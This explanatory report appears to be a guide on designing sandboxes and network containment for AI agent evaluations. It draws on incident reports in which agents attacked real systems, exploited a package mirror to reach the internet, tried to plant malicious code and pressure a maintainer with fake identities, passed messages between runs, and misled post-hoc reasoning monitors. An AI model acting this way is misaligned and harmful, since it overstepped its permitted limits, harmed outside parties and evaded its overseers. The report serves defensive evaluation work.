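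The testers called these environments isolated because they had intended to isolate them. Anthropic acknowledges that carefully validating every internet access path before the evaluations would have helped reveal the problem sooner. In terms of the earlier two-by-two design, the testers believed they were running the arm with restrictions both announced and enforced, but the restrictions were only announced. Any result they reported for an isolated agent would therefore have come from an agent that was not isolated. As in GitLab's case of a job running without its sandbox, the agent could keep working, so the testers could miss the problem.

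The false statement in the prompt also makes the agents' behaviour hard to interpret. Anthropic first wrote that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the exercise. It withdrew that explanation in September, after finding that Claude's reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as simulated despite considerable evidence that it was real. When researchers reran Claude Mythos 5 from points in its transcript with clearer signs that the internet was real, its actions barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous.

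Anthropic now asks evaluators to state boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment, which may be false. It also asks them to verify the network configuration before every evaluation (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

### A permissive arm on the live internet

AISI's *Incident Report* describes an evaluation in late July in which agents had to break into simulated networks. AISI deliberately gave them live internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) gives the usual argument for allowing internet access: real attackers have it, so a test without it may not represent a realistic risk.

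AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet between 25 and 28 July. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm.

| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Share of runs | Actions |
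|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 19 |

The overall rate of 8.2% depends on the mix of models, since more runs with Mythos 5 would probably have raised it. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 4% to 15%. They were not independent, because AISI could start each run on a fresh machine but could not reset the internet, where one agent left public messages, accounts and files that later agents found and used. OpenAI adds that Sol's run reused an access token that another company's agent had left in public.

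The task may also have raised the rate. In several runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the permitted scope. AISI doesn't think this fully explains the behaviour, because some agents went out of scope even when they had the instructions they needed. The prompt also listed the networks the agents were allowed to attack but didn't explicitly say how they could use the internet.

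The 8.2% figure is an estimate of *a*, the share of runs with a forbidden attempt, for these models on this challenge. It does not measure how well a network control would work, because AISI had no control in place to stop these actions. The most serious attempts failed for other reasons, such as a maintainer's caution.

In the same runs, no agent tried to break out of the sandbox that AISI did have, which separated the agents from its internal systems. The runs therefore provide little evidence about that sandbox, and the right label for the result is "never attempted".

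A hardened arm with no internet access would have prevented all 19 actions, but also the downloads that AISI wanted to permit. An allowlist might have allowed the downloads but also some of the harm. Boundary-Bench's allowlist, for example, includes GitHub, where the agent proposed its malicious code.

### What an agent can reach through an allowlist

In July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems while looking for the answers to a security benchmark. OpenAI had restricted the agents' network access to one internal service for installing software packages, much like the package mirror in the running example. That service could connect to the internet to fetch packages, and the agents exploited flaws in it to get internet access themselves.

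The allowlist therefore had a single entry, but the agents could reach far more. As GitLab's warning about allowed services implies, an agent may reach whatever a listed destination can contact for it. It can also reach anyone who reads what it stores there. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how its agents also used the package service this way, leaving messages for agents in other runs, which were supposed to work alone.

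OpenAI had tested and validated this sandbox. A direct probe of a forbidden website could have failed exactly as intended, since the agents got out through flaws that nobody knew about. Testers can't write a probe for an unknown flaw, but they can reduce what an agent would gain by exploiting one:

| Question about the package mirror | Safer arrangement |
|---|---|
| Can it contact other systems? | Copy the necessary packages to it beforehand, then disconnect it |
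| Can the agent store anything on it? | Give the agent's account read access only |
| Do other runs use it? | Start a separate copy for each run |
| Does it hold keys to other systems? | Remove them |

An agent that took over such a mirror would control a disconnected machine containing public software. OpenAI now aims for the same isolation in its own infrastructure, so that compromising one supporting service does not by itself give access to the internet or other internal networks.

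Shared services can distort a test's results even if nobody outside is harmed. If the permissive and hardened arms use the same mirror, an agent in the permissive arm could leave a file that helps an agent in the hardened one. The testers would then find more successful attacks in the hardened arm and might blame its controls.

### The limits of incident evidence

An incident report can show that a failure is possible, but it is much weaker evidence of how often the failure happens, because organisations can report only the cases they find. The first two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic's own search also missed a set of transcripts from machines with internet access, where it later found a fourth incident, from January, bringing the total to seven runs. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other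 case of similar or greater severity.

Rates from different reports aren't comparable. AISI's rate of 8.2% is nearly 2,000 times Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006, or about four per 100,000. But AISI used one difficult challenge and gave every agent internet access, whereas Anthropic's total covers many evaluations in which it thought Claude could have obtained access, including runs where Claude never did. The seventh run wasn't among the 141,006, so it can't be included in that rate. Irregular estimates that incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, but a useful rate would count only the simulations that had an open connection.

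Researchers seldom publish uneventful results, but a note from METR (2026) reports that an initial scan of its evaluations found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. To calculate an upper bound on the rate of such hacking from this result, a reader would need the number of runs and the network access in each.

A single run is also weak evidence of how a model usually behaves. Anthropic noted in July that only its newest model had stopped after recognising a real target, and warned that this was not a controlled comparison. When researchers later restarted that model from points in its transcript, it continued the attack in most of the new runs.

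Anthropic has since turned parts of the incidents into repeatable tests. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so they might behave differently on the real internet.

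Most of the published evidence comes from organisations with an interest in how that evidence is perceived. Irregular traces the problem to a single evaluation scenario, whereas Anthropic describes a different scenario for each of its first three incidents. The accounts may differ because Irregular's post concentrates on one of those incidents. The Record quotes a critic, Woodward, as complaining that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader."

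Outside reviews help, but the company under review may set their limits. OpenAI asked two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's own timeline runs from 12 May to 19 July. Anthropic's arrangement with METR is more open. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR may publish its assessments of incidents without prior approval, subject to limited redactions.

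### Running the permissive arm safely

A permissive arm can place few restrictions on the agent inside the experiment without connecting it to the real internet. In the running example, the agent can write anywhere on its own machine, read the planted key and send files to an outside server, but that server and every other website the agent can reach are simulated. Outer containment blocks all other connections, including any from the package mirror. This containment is the same in both arms, so it can't account for a difference between them.

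The usual exception is the connection to the model, which often runs on its developer's servers. Anthropic recommends that this be the only outside connection by default and that the key for it stay outside the test environment. Testers also have to turn off web search and any other tools that run on the developer's servers.

A closed network also prevents agents from reaching a real website that shares a fictional company's name. The testers decide which server each name leads to, so a request for the fictional company can reach only the simulated company's server, even if someone owns the name on the internet. Irregular had checked its fictional company's name but missed the real website, and it now plans to repeat such checks because people register new domains all the time.

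Closing the network makes the test less realistic, since an agent can't download a tool that nobody thought to provide. Testers can put likely tools on the mirror beforehand and add others after pilot runs. Irregular argues that some evaluations need controlled internet access, and AISI is building finer network controls for that purpose. But the live internet is a poor baseline for a sandbox comparison, because it changes between runs and keeps whatever earlier agents left behind.

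#### Checking the outer boundary

Before each run, a few probes can confirm that both boundaries are where the testers think they are:

| Probe | Permissive arm | Hardened arm |
|---|---|---|
| Contact the simulated outside server | Succeeds | Denied |
| Contact a real server that the testers own | Fails | Fails |
| Contact that real server from the package mirror | Fails | Fails |

The second probe is more informative in the permissive arm. In the hardened arm, the proxy under test may deny the request before it reaches the outer boundary, so a failed request would not show that the boundary is closed. The testers should also confirm that the real server is running and that their outer monitor recorded each failed request.

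OpenAI's sandbox failed after validation, so scripted probes are not enough to test sandboxes for capable agents. Anthropic advises evaluators to have the model under test review the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses and then try to escape. The test should run under close human supervision, without internet access, and ideally inside a second sandbox. The evaluators tell the model to stop and report if it gets out.

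#### Keys, tasks and instructions

Credentials planted in a test should not give access to any real system. The Hacker News describes a test by the security company Varonis in which a single email got an agent to forward cloud keys and customer records to an outside address. The keys were fake and the business data was synthetic, so the leak harmed nobody. But fake keys are a sufficient safeguard only in a closed network. In the OpenAI and Irregular incidents, agents also found and used real credentials that people had left exposed on the internet.

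Every task should be solvable within the rules. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the benchmark involved in the Hugging Face incident, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. AISI and Anthropic now both call for checking that a challenge is solvable. Testers comparing two sandboxes should check this in each one, because an agent in the hardened sandbox would have an extra reason to look for a way out if the restrictions alone made its task impossible.

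Anthropic also wants every prompt to state which targets and actions are in scope. This safety measure interferes with the measurement, because telling an agent not to contact outside systems reveals one of the rules under test and will probably reduce attempts. If the outer containment is sound, testers can use the same scope statement in both sandboxes and accept fewer attempts. They can make up for the missing attempts with a script that always carries out the attack.

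#### Monitoring and stopping

The outer monitor should record network traffic directly rather than rely on what the agent writes. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they were misled by the model's claim that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic's separate monitors, which block actions during a run, reliably caught such behaviour.

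Irregular's problem was that ordinary security software raises constant alarms during a hacking exercise, because most of the agent's legitimate actions look suspicious. Outer containment allows a much simpler alarm at the boundary. Only the connection to the model should carry traffic out of the experiment, so any attempt to send other traffic out is worth investigating.

AISI contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the unsanctioned activity had begun three days earlier. Nobody had set up live monitoring for that evaluation. OpenAI wasn't running its monitors on its evaluations either. It estimates that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. In a closed test, software can cut the connection and end the run as soon as traffic reaches the outer boundary, and people can investigate afterwards.

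The run should also stop if the monitor fails or if an agent finds material from another run. Testers shouldn't restart until they understand the cause. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents with forbidden internet access. In early July, after an outage, OpenAI rebuilt the package service and resumed its security evaluations without recognising the wider problem. By 8 July, agents had regained internet access.

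Testers should let a run continue after the agent reads the planted key or contacts the simulated server. The test is meant to measure these actions, and if the run stopped at the first one, testers would not see what the agent does next. When a run ends at the outer boundary, testers should report it under a separate label. Agents in the permissive arm will probably reach that boundary far more often, so leaving those runs out would make the permissive arm look safer than it was.
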